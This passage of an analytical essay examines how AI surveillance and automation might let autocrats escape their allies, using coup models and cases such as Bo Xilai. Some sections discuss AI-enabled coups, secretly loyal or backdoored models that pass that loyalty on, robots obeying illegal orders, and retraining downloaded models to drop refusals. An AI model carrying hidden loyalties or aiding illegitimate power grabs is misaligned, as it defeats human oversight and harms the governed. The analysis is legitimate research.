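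The paper also describes a way to monitor officials without reading their messages. Chinese censors often leave posts about local corruption online, which lets the leadership learn from citizens how local officials behave. Even an official who is careful about what he says can't easily control what thousands of residents write about him.

*Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) studies a different tool, online disinformation. In 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014, autocrats whose regimes spread more of it were more likely to stay in power. Yoo and Moon argue that it helps rulers justify purges, silence rival elites and deter them from mobilising. For instance, a ruler who wants to dismiss a popular general could first spread a false story that the general works for a foreign power.

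The study looks at the survival of leaders, which is more relevant here than the survival of whole regimes. But an autocrat can survive because protesters stay at home or because his colleagues don't move against him, so longer survival doesn't show that disinformation worked on the elite. The data also end in 2014, and spreading false stories about insiders is different from reading their messages. The study supports the view that digital tools can protect a ruler, but provides little evidence about AI monitoring.

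### Could monitoring provoke an early coup?

Sudduth's model implies that allies who see effective monitoring coming should attack before it works. In the example from Boix and Svolik, a plot of eight has about a 50 percent chance of staying secret and succeeding against a ruler without AI, but about a 6 percent chance once detection is better and punishment surer. If winning a coup is worth 0.8 of what the regime can share out, as in the earlier purge example, the allies can demand 0.40 today and only 0.04 later. The ruler could promise to continue giving them 0.40, but nothing would make him keep that promise once the system was running.

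Rulers have run a similar risk by creating new security forces to protect themselves from the army. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) finds that such forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed but don't reduce the number of attempts. Creating a new force also raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin 2020) attributes this increased risk to resentment in the regular army.

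The risk of a coup seems to depend on the type of force a ruler creates. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin finds a higher risk in the year after a ruler creates an intelligence service or a popular militia, but no significant increase after he creates a presidential guard or a militarised police force. Of these, an intelligence service is the most similar to an AI monitoring system. However, De Bruin acknowledges that the data can't rule out the possibility that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

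AI monitoring might provoke the army less than a new militia would. A militia takes money, weapons and recruits that officers want for themselves, and everyone can see it training. Monitoring software needs no barracks and little money, and a ruler can install it on phones and servers that his ministries already use. His allies may not learn about it until it is working, if at all.

The ruler can also introduce monitoring gradually. A coup is dangerous even for those who win, so allies will usually put up with small losses. Suppose they tolerate any step that reduces what they can demand by less than 0.10. The ruler could then reduce it from 0.40 to 0.04 in four steps, such as new official phones, a central email server, an anti-corruption database and finally software that searches all three. Allies who foresaw the whole sequence would rebel at the first step, but each step has an innocent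 explanation. Svolik describes rulers gradually taking power from their allies in the same way, but through appointments rather than software.

But monitoring that nobody knows about can catch plotters without deterring them. To deter his allies from plotting, the ruler has to let them believe that he is watching. If he does that before the system works well, he warns them and gives them time to act. He would do better to keep the monitoring secret until it works and then publicly punish someone to frighten the rest.

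Timing may also help the ruler, since his allies are often weakest just after a failed coup. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators divide their armed forces despite the risk of military retaliation, and builds on research that finds timing essential.

De Bruin's findings also suggest a limit to what monitoring can do once a coup has begun. In sixteen case studies, rival forces defeated coups mainly because some soldiers had reason to resist, and much less because dividing the forces made it hard for plotters to coordinate. AI monitoring works almost entirely by making coordination harder. If a small group escapes detection, the ruler still needs armed people who will fight for him.

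An early coup is most likely where the ruler can't install the monitoring system without his allies' help. If the army runs its own phones and servers, he has to ask the generals for access, and they will learn of the plan while they can still stop it.

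## Who controls the surveillance, and can insiders use AI against the ruler?

Even if the generals give up control of their phones and servers, someone other than the ruler has to run the system that reads their messages, choose what it flags and decide which alerts reach him. That person can use the system for his own purposes. *Preventive Repression* (2018), a formal model of rulers and their security agencies, calls one version of this problem "politics", in which agents use their position to gain influence at the ruler's expense. Some agents have gone further, such as the intelligence chiefs who joined the plots against Khrushchev and Park.

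### Fewer watchers with more power

AI can replace most of the people who used to listen to calls and read letters. That removes many possible traitors, but it gives those who remain more control over the surveillance. Suppose six of a ruler's 600 listeners are disloyal. They can hide about 1 percent of what the elite says. But a plot among eight people involves many conversations, and loyal listeners will hear most of them.

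Now suppose AI does the listening and three administrators run it, each able to remove names from the list of people it monitors. If each has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of being disloyal, there is about a 3 percent chance that at least one is disloyal and can hide a whole plot. The ruler could require two administrators to approve every change, which would cut the chance to about 0.03 percent if their loyalties were independent. But one chief usually appoints and supervises all three, so the rule may not help much if he joins the plot.

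AI protects a ruler least from the security chief, who mattered most in past coups. Ordinary staff can protect a ruler from their own boss, as a bodyguard tried to do when he warned Khrushchev's son of the plot against his father. A security chief with six technicians has fewer subordinates who might warn the ruler than a chief with thousands of officers.

A ruler can try to pick a harmless spy chief. Gehlbach argues in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* that an incompetent ruler may do best without any deputy, like Uganda's Idi Amin, who often served as his own defence minister. A very capable ruler can risk a capable deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü in Turkey. If software does most of the analysis, a ruler may no longer need a brilliant spy chief and could give the job to a dull loyalist. That should make him somewhat safer, but even a dull chief would have access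 to everyone's secrets.

The staff also have less reason than the ruler's relatives to stay loyal to him as he loses power, because the next ruler will probably want the same system. Venezuela's surveillance infrastructure stayed fully operational after the leadership changed, according to DFRLab's *Digital Authoritarianism* (March 2026).

### Engineers and foreign suppliers

Many rulers can't build surveillance systems themselves, so they also have to trust whoever sells them. Kazakhstan was the first foreign government to buy from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells national internet-filtering systems. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) describes leaked documents showing that Geedge worked with President Tokayev. A researcher at InterSecLab, a group that studied the leak, found that the company's employees manage the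 system from China. They also share data on clients' internet users with students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Geedge can disable its licences when a subscription ends, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). A supplier with that power could threaten to cut off a ruler's surveillance when he needs it. The supplier's government might also learn which of his ministers were unhappy, and could warn him, keep quiet or contact them. Geedge's product filters a whole country's traffic and wasn't built to watch an elite, but officials use the same networks, so it could monitor them too unless someone exempts them.

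A foreign supplier may want the regime to survive but not care much who leads it, just as Moscow could often work with a new leader from the same party.

A ruler can avoid remote management by running a downloadable model on his own machines, but he then depends on local engineers and on whoever trained the model. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that a model can carry a hidden loyalty or a backdoor, which may stay dormant during testing and activate only in certain situations.

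This limits what a ruler can learn by testing the system. He could ask ten trusted officers to each fake a plot and see whether the alerts arrive. If the system missed a quarter of all plots at random, it would have only about a 6 percent chance of catching all ten, so the test would probably show that it was unreliable. But the test would not reveal whether somebody had altered the system to ignore a particular general.

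The same dependence could arise without sabotage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that governments that come to rely on advanced AI for critical operations may pass political power to the companies or individuals who control it, even if nobody intends this.

### Could the ruler become AI's puppet?

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels in Noema, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that a dictator should fear the AI itself. He says powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while none fell to a democratic revolution. In his view, a dictator who relies on AI takes on a subordinate far more capable than himself, which he has no chance of controlling. Because one person holds all the power in a dictatorship, controlling that person is enough to control the state. Harari adds that autocrats tend to be paranoid,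 which makes them easy to manipulate.

Harari had described a more gradual version in 2020, in a conversation with Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, that Barmé (2020) published in *Viral Alarm*. He imagined China's Communist Party letting an algorithm appoint lower-ranking officials. The algorithm monitors party members and learns from experience, and the leaders come to trust it even though nobody understands its choices any more. By the time the Politburo wants to take back control, the algorithm has already chosen all the officials below the Politburo. This would require only a handful of people to trust the algorithm in a dictatorship, compared with millions in a democracy.

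Harari offered this as a plot for a science fiction novel, and public evidence from China shows nothing close to it. Officials in Hunan checked even Zero Trust's results, and people still decide whom to promote and whom to arrest. In *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (China Leadership Monitor, 2024), the political scientist says that China's surveillance relies mainly on labour and organisation, with technology in support. Party committees at every level oversee the security agencies.

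But human approval of the system's recommendations would not disprove Harari's argument, because in his story the officials keep their titles and still sign the papers. A better test would be how often they reject the recommendations, and whether they can find out independently that the system was wrong. A president who sees only the alerts can't judge what the system left out. Pei says outsiders know little about how China's high-tech surveillance works in practice, so we can't apply this test there.

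China's rules on government AI don't clearly guard against the danger. The country's internet regulator has issued *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The guidelines encourage officials to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and prediction. They urge lower levels of government to use the same systems as their superiors, but according to CSET they include no guidance on how governments should choose a model.

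A shared system makes it harder for a local boss to build a private one, which should please the leadership. But one flaw or hidden change in the shared system could affect every level at once. In the conversation with Harari, Tang suggested that people protect themselves by using several AI assistants that check one another, so that the others can warn them if one works against their interests. A ruler could do this too, although models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

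*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues, much as Harari does, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents can break the law and act against the regime in ways it can't prevent. Both arguments are about AI that pursues goals the ruler doesn't share. Even without such goals in the AI, a security chief could make a dictator his puppet by controlling what the AI showed him. The chief might hide a few alerts, exaggerate others and let the ruler remove the chief's rivals one by one. This seems the more immediate danger, because it requires only a disloyal official and a ruler who trusts what the AI shows him.

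### Insiders with surveillance of their own

Rulers often divide surveillance between several agencies so that no single agency can threaten them. Pei told Parete (*China's Sentinel State*, 2024) that one large agency like the Stasi could eventually threaten the ruling party, so China spreads the work over many agencies and civilians. Local governments also cover about 85 percent of the country's domestic security spending, according to China Leadership Monitor.

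Dividing control of surveillance makes it harder for one chief to keep information from the ruler, but it lets more insiders spy on one another. Bo Xilai, the party chief of Chongqing until March 2012, spied on other leaders before modern AI. According to The National's *Bo Xilai eavesdropped on China president*, he and his police chief, Wang Lijun, set up a wiretapping operation as part of a crackdown on organised crime, and in August 2011 it picked up a phone call between a visiting minister and President Hu Jintao. SBS's *Bo Xilai 'spied on other Chinese leaders'* reports that Bo was seeking a place in the top leadership and wiretapped almost every senior leader who came to the city to learn what they said about him.

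The central government's anti-bugging equipment detected the tap on Hu's call, which contributed to Bo's fall. Wang, who handled surveillance for Bo, also fell out with him and fled to an American consulate, according to PBS's *Ousted Leader Bo Xilai Reported to Have Wiretapped China's President*. The wiretapping story comes from unnamed people with official or party connections who spoke to The New York Times after Bo had lost power, so some of it may be exaggerated.

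Investigators later made a similar accusation against Zhou Yongkang, China's former security chief. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by China Digital Times, he used phone taps and other methods to collect information on leaders' family wealth, private lives and political views. The former head of Beijing's state security bureau reportedly helped him.

This information was useful to both men even if neither was planning a coup. An official who knows about a rival's bribes can block the rival's promotion or force him to cooperate. Digital surveillance could therefore make coups rarer while making fights between factions worse. Two ministers who each hold a file on the other are unlikely to trust each other enough to plot against the president, but each has a reason to denounce the other first.

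Martínez Pérez, by contrast, expects AI surveillance to centralise information at the top of the regime. Both outcomes seem possible, depending on who holds the data. A president who has the only complete archive can use it against every faction. If the army, the police and the party keep separate archives, he may spend much of his time judging accusations he can't check.

AI makes the second situation more likely because reading the material has become cheap. At the earlier estimate of about $126 per insider per year, a governor or a rich minister could easily pay to analyse his colleagues' messages, but he would have difficulty getting them.

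He could buy some kinds of data. In The CyberWire's *Research Saturday* (2025), researchers from the security company SpyCloud describe a Chinese black market supplied by insiders with lasting access to data sources. The Register's *How Chinese insiders are stealing data* (2024) reports that even the sensitive information of high-ranking Communist Party officials is for sale. The sellers want money and would probably sell to a rival minister as readily as to a fraudster.

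Compromising files can also make a ruler's information worse. In a model by Hubert and Little, a superior who holds such a file can get more honest reports from a subordinate, because he can threaten the subordinate's reputation. But files can leak by accident, and an organisation may suffer just because everyone knows it keeps them. In some cases a subordinate who would have told the truth stops reporting anything. AI monitoring would create such a file on almost every insider, whether or not the ruler wanted one.

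### Hiding from the system and misleading it

Allies can also try to keep their conversations out of the system. Pei mentions wearing a mask or putting a phone in a bag that blocks its signal. These methods suit ordinary citizens better than ministers, because colleagues would notice a minister wearing a mask. Unlike dissidents, though, two ministers can talk in a corridor at work without leaving a message or an unusual journey in the records.

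But senior officials seldom travel alone, so an official who leaves his phone at home may still be tracked through his driver's phone. When Israel was tracking Iran's leadership, one hacked traffic camera showed where officials' bodyguards and drivers liked to park at Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's compound, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Lawfare.

Surveillance can also endanger the ruler who built it, as the Iranian case shows. A joint American and Israeli airstrike killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and hacked Iranian cameras helped the attackers plan it, according to sources cited in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*. A cyber operation disrupted the mobile phone system near the compound so that Khamenei's guards could not receive warnings.

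Foreign intelligence services did this, not the ruler's allies, and they had far greater resources than most plotters. But a plotter in the interior ministry might not need to hack anything. The security researcher Matt Brown told Scientific American that getting into a government's private camera network is the hard part. The cameras inside may not require passwords, because their designers assumed no enemy would get that far. The officials who run the network already have that access, and could use it to see where the ruler is and which units are nearby.

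Insiders could also feed the system false evidence. As Talgatova (2026) notes in *Information Control in Autocracies*, a ruler needs credible information about what his elite intends. Someone who has used AI to read years of a general's messages has good material for forging new ones. A rival minister could use such forgeries to turn the ruler against a loyal colleague. No public case shows insiders using AI to frame one of the ruler's allies, but a purge based on a successful forgery would look like an ordinary one.

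Suppose a ruler has genuine recordings of three insiders plotting, and someone adds convincing forgeries that implicate six loyal insiders. A third of the recordings are now real, so a ruler who purges anyone more than 20 percent likely to be plotting will purge all nine people. If there are 15 forgeries instead, only a sixth of the recordings are real. A ruler who knows this will ignore them all, which protects the three plotters who were recorded.

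A few forged recordings can lead a ruler to purge loyal allies, and if forgeries become common, the ruler can't trust genuine recordings either. A careful ruler can check a recording against other data, such as where a general was on the evening he was supposedly recorded. This works less well if the forger runs the archive and can change the location records too.

### Noticing power grabs sooner

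The ruler's allies could use AI to watch for early power grabs, which can look like ordinary decisions. A minister may notice that the president has put a cousin in charge of one garrison but miss similar changes in the customs service and the capital's police. AI could search decrees, budgets and appointments across the government and find the pattern.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the allies think there is a 10 percent chance that the ruler is trying to free himself from them. A ruler who is trying to do this gives 60 percent of important posts to relatives and old friends, while one who isn't gives them 20 percent. The allies should raise their estimate to 25 percent after one such appointment, 50 percent after two in a row, and 75 percent after three. An ally who sees only the appointment in his own ministry may stay at 25 percent, while someone who sees all three has good reason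 to act.

If several allies can run the same search of public records and get the same answer, each can also guess that the others know it, without anyone having to speak first. AI could also help them use trade and tax data to estimate the regime's income, which would do part of the job that Boix and Svolik give to councils.

The ruler can respond by hiding appointments, using people with no visible link to him, or keeping budgets secret. An ally who asks a government AI system whether the ruler is gathering power may trigger an alert about himself. The ally could instead run a downloadable model on a private computer, but he would have to explain the files if anyone found them.

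Noticing a power grab is also much easier than stopping it. In the earlier example, a ruler needed four successful power grabs, each with a one-in-five risk of removal. Suppose that risk comes from a 40 percent chance that the allies notice and a 50 percent chance that their plot then succeeds. AI might help them notice 80 percent of power grabs. But in the previous section's example, better detection of plots and more certain punishment cut a plot's chance of success from about 50 percent to 6 percent. If the allies try to remove the ruler every time they notice, his chances of completing all four power grabs are as follows.

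| | Plots succeed 50% of the time | Plots succeed 6% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Allies notice 40% of power grabs | 41% | 91% |
| Allies notice 80% of power grabs | 13% | 82% |

If the allies alone have AI, the ruler usually fails. If both sides have it, he is twice as likely to succeed as when neither does. The allies benefit only if monitoring cuts their plots' chance of success by less than half.

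AI surveillance probably favours the ruler in most regimes where he controls the system. He can order officials to hand over their phones, while they have to monitor him using public records and whatever data they can steal or buy. His advantage is smaller where his allies run their own agencies, and it could disappear if the head of surveillance sides with those allies. That official may gain more from AI than the ruler or his other allies, since both need his help.

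Allies also do better if they can act without a secret plot. Members of a party committee that meets on fixed dates and has the power to dismiss the leader still have to sound each other out privately, but they don't have to arrange a suspicious meeting or move any troops. Early warning helps them much more than it helps generals who can remove the ruler only by a coup. Martínez Pérez also expects surveillance to do less to unite older parties around the ruler. If that is right, allies in a long-established party may have the best chance of using AI's warnings, provided they act before the ruler stops calling the meetings.

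## Can AI let a ruler govern without allies?

A ruler who reads every message his generals send still depends on them, because if they all refused to work, nobody would command the garrisons or run the prisons. Monitoring makes such people easier to control, but he would no longer need their consent if AI did their work.

In Boix and Svolik's model, replacing allies raises λ, the ruler's own share of power. For example, a customs minister is powerful because thousands of officers follow his orders. If software controlled by the palace assesses the goods instead, much of that power moves to the ruler.

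### How the ruler's own power affects the bargain

The table returns to the worked example with r = 4, where the ruler can identify everyone who joins a failed rebellion.

| Ruler's share of power λ | Income he owes his allies | Allies who must rebel | Chance a rebellion succeeds | Patience the ruler needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.22 | 0.69 |
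| 0.35 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| 0.39 | 0.21 | 95% | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

As a ruler grows stronger, he at first finds it slightly easier to keep his word, because he needs fewer allies and gains less by cheating them. After that, the falling risk of a rebellion matters more, and cheating becomes more attractive. A ruler whose patience is 0.70 would cheat his allies at a share of 0.20, pay them at 0.30 and cheat them again at 0.35. At 0.40 he has no reason to pay them.

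Monitoring makes this happen sooner. At a share of 0.35, the ruler needs a patience of only 0.42 if r is 1, but 0.74 if r is 4. With the weaker punishment, the allies keep most of their power over him until his share is close to 0.40, whereas with the stronger one they lose it gradually as his share rises toward that level.

The ruler doesn't have to automate the whole state to govern without allies. In the example, he starts with 0.2 of all power and the country's notables hold the other 0.8. If AI transferred a quarter of their power to him, he would have 0.4, and nobody could form a government without him. If it transferred half, he would have 0.6 and could govern alone.

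Between 0.4 and 0.6, the ruler still needs some allies, and they could refuse to work for him. The model does not include this option. How much a refusal would hurt him depends on what he needs them to do.

### Why a ruler can gain from being removable

People will not fight for a leader who can safely cheat them afterwards. Myerson (2008) concludes in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that a leader can therefore gain by giving his supporters the power to remove him.

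His model has leaders competing to rule an island, each with a band of captains. In his numerical example, the island yields an income of 90 a year and a new challenger arrives every five years on average. Fighting a battle costs each captain 5. A leader with n captains beats a rival who has m captains with probability

p = n^1.5/(n^1.5 + m^1.5)

Captains fight only if they expect enough pay afterwards. If c is the cost of fighting, a the number of challengers expected per year and d the rate at which people discount future income, each captain needs a yearly income of at least

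c(d + a)/p

In the example, d is 0.05. If both sides have 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning, and a captain needs 5 × 0.25/0.5, or 2.5 a year. The leader pays the captains 75 in total and keeps 15.

Once he has won, he has no use for the captains until the next challenger arrives. If W is what he pays them, his position is worth

(90 − W)/(d + a − ap)

An honest leader's position is therefore worth 15/0.15, or 100. If he pays nobody, he keeps all 90 but has no chance against the next challenger, so p is zero and his position is worth 90/0.25, or 360. He would rather cheat, and the captains can foresee this, so nobody fights for him in the first place.

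The leader can solve this problem with a court, where the captains meet, learn whether he has cheated any of them, and can depose him at once if he has. Cheating is then worth nothing to him, so he prefers the 100 he gets by being honest. In the example, the equilibrium is 30 captains on each side, where neither leader would gain from having more or fewer.

Myerson compares this with an "absolute" leader, who deals with each captain separately, so no captain learns how he has treated the others. This leader can't credibly recruit anyone against a rival with more than about 12 captains. If AI monitoring made allies too afraid to talk to one another, it would push a ruler towards the same position. He would be safe from his own court but could have few willing defenders when a serious challenger appeared.

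But monitoring also makes it harder for challengers to appear. If it meant that one appeared every fifty years on average instead of every five, a ruler who paid nobody would last an average of fifty years. Myerson treats Stalin and Ivan the Terrible as exceptions to his theory. He argues that such tyrants' early supporters must have misjudged them, since nobody would knowingly help a man take power if he was going to rule by terror.

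### Does the argument survive if machines do the fighting?

Suppose a leader owns machines that fight as well as 30 captains and cost 75 a year to run. He has the same chance of winning as before and keeps the same 15, but he no longer needs a court to make his promises believable, because there are no captains he could cheat. Machines can therefore change his position even if they are no cheaper or better than people.

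If the machines cost nothing to run, the ruler's position in peacetime is worth 600 instead of 100. Even a much weaker force could tempt him. By Myerson's formulas, free machines only as strong as about eight captains would give him the same expected income just before a battle as 30 paid captains, although he would lose seven battles out of eight. A real ruler who expected to be killed if he lost would want better odds.

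Partial automation also weakens the remaining supporters. In Myerson's model, a leader who could replace any captain at no cost would have no reason to pay any of them, so the captains need some control over whom he recruits. A general has little leverage to demand his share if the ruler could replace his brigade with drones within a year.

The argument still applies to leaders who haven't yet won power. A challenger without machines needs volunteers, and they should ask whether he will still need them once he controls the state's arsenal. The more easily he could replace them, the less reason they have to trust his promises now. AI could thus make it harder to recruit people for a rebellion and easier for a ruler already in office to do without supporters.

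People also have to build, arm and repair the machines. If those people can stop the machines from working, the ruler depends on them as he did on his captains, and he has to keep his promises to them instead.

### Loyal ministers or competent ones

Rulers also need allies for advice, and a good adviser can be dangerous. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a dictator who doesn't know whether she is vulnerable to being overthrown. She can choose a safe policy, which has a certain downside, or a risky one, which has no downside unless she is vulnerable, in which case it brings her down. An adviser investigates and reports to her, but he may lie and say she is safe if he expects to do well under her opponents.

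A more competent adviser can be surer that betraying the dictator will work. Suppose a dictator is vulnerable half the time, and that loyalty is worth 2 to an adviser, a successful betrayal 3 and a failed one 0 (these numbers are invented). If an adviser whose findings are right 95 percent of the time finds that she is vulnerable, betraying her is worth 2.85 to him on average, so he does it. An adviser who is right only 60 percent of the time could expect 1.80 after the same finding, so he stays loyal. The dictator may therefore prefer the less competent adviser.

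A dictator with a record of repression is a more dangerous enemy once overthrown, so her successors are more likely to execute her. She has more to lose from a betrayal, so she chooses less competent advisers. Egorov and Sonin note that Vladimir Putin has given senior government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards.

AI could give a ruler competent advice with less risk of betrayal than a human adviser, since a model has no career to pursue under the next government. Egorov and Sonin say that a ruler who relies on what only a subordinate knows is in effect sharing power with him. If AI can check the defence minister's claims about the army, the minister loses that power, unless he controls the data that the AI uses.

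*Algorithmic A-Legality* objects that machines cannot be truly loyal. Parties and armies depend on honour, sacrifice and commitment to a cause, which software can only simulate. A ruler might not care whether the loyalty is real as long as the software obeys. But the objection has some force in an unforeseen emergency. A devoted bodyguard will probably improvise to save the ruler, while an AI system's behaviour is harder to predict in a situation unlike any in its training.

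### AI that obeys one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a ruler might do without supporters. The report, written for the research organisation Forethought, is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It mainly considers how a small group could seize power, including in a democracy, but notes that an autocrat could use many of the same methods to strengthen his hold on power.

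They are most worried about armies. In one of their scenarios, a government under military pressure buys robots to replace soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots then carry out his illegal orders in some situations, and this can happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the government bought them. A head of state can plausibly claim that an army's machines should obey its commander-in-chief, and a crisis leaves little time to object.

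*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways security forces restrain a government. They can overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and they can refuse particular orders. Replacing these forces with machines that always obeyed the ruler would remove both restraints. In Naunihal Singh's account of coups, most officers wait to see who is winning before they take sides. A fully automated unit would obey whoever controlled it, so officers' hesitation would no longer help or hinder plotters.

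Automating the army could also make coups easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that someone could take over an automated army through political subversion, hacking or instructions that insiders had planted in it. Coups have rarely needed large forces. Davidson and colleagues cite successful ones by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana. A general with a few hundred machines that obeyed only him would not have to persuade his own men to join a coup.

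So λ rises only if the ruler controls the machines. If each general commands his own drones, automation doesn't strengthen the ruler against his allies and may weaken him.

Davidson and colleagues also describe how an AI secretly loyal to a company's chief executive could pass that loyalty on to the new models it helps develop, and eventually to military systems. In April 2025 they thought that this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover. A dictator who buys his AI abroad could be a victim of such a scheme, while one who controls a leading laboratory could use it against his own allies.

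Their third worry is that a few people could have much stronger AI than everyone else. A president might reserve the best system for himself on security grounds and use it to plan against rivals who relied on weaker ones. Most dictators would need help from abroad to do this, because few dictatorships have AI laboratories close to the world's best.

### Safeguards that allies could demand

The proposed safeguards are meant to stop any one person from directing enough AI to take over a state. Davidson and colleagues want orders to military AI to pass through several officials or require several senior officers' approval. They also want governments to buy military systems from several independent developers. They want developers to log and review how people use their models, and to protect the models from tampering, including by the developers' own senior executives.

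Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties and would need access to more than the finished system. In an experiment the report describes, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, but a team that could only question the model did not.

These proposals were designed for democracies, but some would also suit a dictator's allies well. If three generals must each approve an order before the drones can move, the ruler cannot use them alone. His allies could demand such a rule before letting him buy the drones.

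They would have to do so while he still needed them, and there would still be nobody to enforce his promise. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They hope that leaders will accept limits anyway, because nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power. A dictator has much less reason to accept them, because he can already expect to be in that position.

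### What still needs people in late 2026

Ministries can hand far more of their work to AI than armies can. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models can read, translate and draft most of the documents an official handles. A ruler could use them to check budgets, assess taxes and write orders without the staff who used to do this work. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that AI was still too limited to help much with a coup, but that judgement is now badly out of date for office work.

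The argument that a ruler needs other people's help has dated less for physical force. Cameras and software can find a wanted minister, but police officers still have to arrest him, and guards have to keep him in prison. Drones do much of the killing in the war in Ukraine, and some can steer themselves towards a target, but soldiers still launch and repair them, and infantry still hold ground. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 once factories make enough of them. They add that the technology must improve significantly before robots can match people at every task.

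A ruler today can automate surveillance and paperwork more fully than coercion, and coercion usually decides whether a coup succeeds. A finance minister may lose much of his power to software while the commander of the capital's garrison loses very little. Civilian allies could therefore become easier to dismiss, and officers relatively stronger, before the balance of power between the ruler and his allies as a whole changes.

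Partial automation may still help the ruler by letting him be choosier about whom he employs. Suppose controlling a capital takes 10,000 police officers, or 1,000 with drones and cameras. He might not be able to fill 10,000 posts with relatives, old comrades and men from his home region, but he may well be able to fill 1,000. Saddam Hussein filled important posts in much this way without AI. However, each of the 1,000 officers would matter ten times as much, so a hundred defections would put the ruler in more danger.

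### Developers' rules against seizing power

AI developers can train their models to refuse to help with power grabs. Davidson and colleagues recommend writing this into the documents that describe how a model should behave, and into contracts with governments. They thought the rules in force in April 2025 had not been designed with coups in mind.

Anthropic has since addressed the problem in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have. The company published the document in January and uses it in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes a passage that compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Under the constitution, Claude should likewise refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks.

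If this works, it restores some of the discretion lost when automation replaces officials, because the model might also refuse a president's order. But Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes. The constitution also applies only to the company's general-access models, so it doesn't settle how a specialised model would behave.

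Critics doubt that a company's instructions to its own product can serve as a constitution. Lawfare argues that a political constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not set out to do. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, says in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the document contains little about how anyone could hold Anthropic to its aims.

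Even a model that follows the rules might not recognise a power grab. Davidson and colleagues point out that parts of one can look like legal work, and that a pattern may emerge only over many separate sessions. A request to search ministers' emails for bribes looks much the same whether the president wants to stop corruption or get rid of rivals. He can also lie to the model, for example by claiming that a loyal general is planning a massacre. AI usually has less information about its situation than a human official, so it may be easier to deceive.

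In a dictatorship, some of these rules could even protect the ruler. Davidson and colleagues want AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, but a dictator can often write the law, and his allies usually have to break it to remove him. Military AI that strictly followed both rules might help him dismiss a general by decree and then refuse to help the general resist. Anthropic's wording depends on legitimacy instead of legality, which leaves more room for interpretation. It is hard to predict how a model would apply that standard to a secret plot by one group of unelected men against another.

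A developer's rules apply only to its own models. A ruler can download a model such as DeepSeek's and train it further until it stops refusing, because almost any further training can make a model depart from its original rules. He can also pay for a new model. Davidson and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train would cost about $110 million two years later, which many dictatorships could afford. The ruler would then choose the rules himself, although he would have to trust the engineers who put them into the model.

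## What happens when one person rules unchecked?

Allies who can remove a dictator use that power mainly to protect themselves. The public may benefit too, because ministers and generals who don't fear arrest can object to a reckless war or mass killing. If AI surveillance made a ruler impossible to remove, the public could lose this indirect protection. Research on personalist rule gives a rough idea of how much that protection matters.

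### How to measure one person's power

The personal power scores that rose after failed coups are based on eight facts that outsiders can often establish. Geddes, Wright and Frantz chose four facts about the security forces and four about the party and appointments.

| Army and police | Party and appointments |
|---|---|
| The ruler personally controls the security services | He alone fills the high offices |
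| He has set up an armed unit loyal only to him | He has founded a party to support him |
| He promotes officers for loyalty or a shared background | He picks the party's executive committee |
| He has jailed or killed officers from other groups without trial | That committee doesn't exist, or it approves whatever he decides |

A simple count would treat all eight facts as equally informative. The researchers instead use a type of model that also serves to score exams, where some questions reveal more about a pupil than others. In a standard version, the chance that a ruler with personal power θ shows a given feature is

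1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here d is the level of power at which a ruler is as likely as not to have the feature, and a is how closely the feature tracks power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 2 for both features, and d is 0 for filling the high offices alone and 1.5 for having a powerless party committee. A ruler whose θ is 1 then has an 88 percent chance of filling the offices alone and a 27 percent chance of having a powerless committee. The model estimates the most likely θ from the observed facts, and the researchers convert it to the final score.

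The score can change during one ruler's time in office. Vladimir Putin's rose from 0.54 to 0.61 during the 2000s. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright finds that personal rule is largely unrelated to the usual measures of how democratic a country is. A ruler can therefore take power from his allies while elections and parliament stay much as they were.

AI could make these scores less reliable, because a ruler's score might barely change while his allies lost the power to remove him. If he kept his generals obedient by reading their messages, he might not need a new guard or a purge, and he could leave the party's committees in place.

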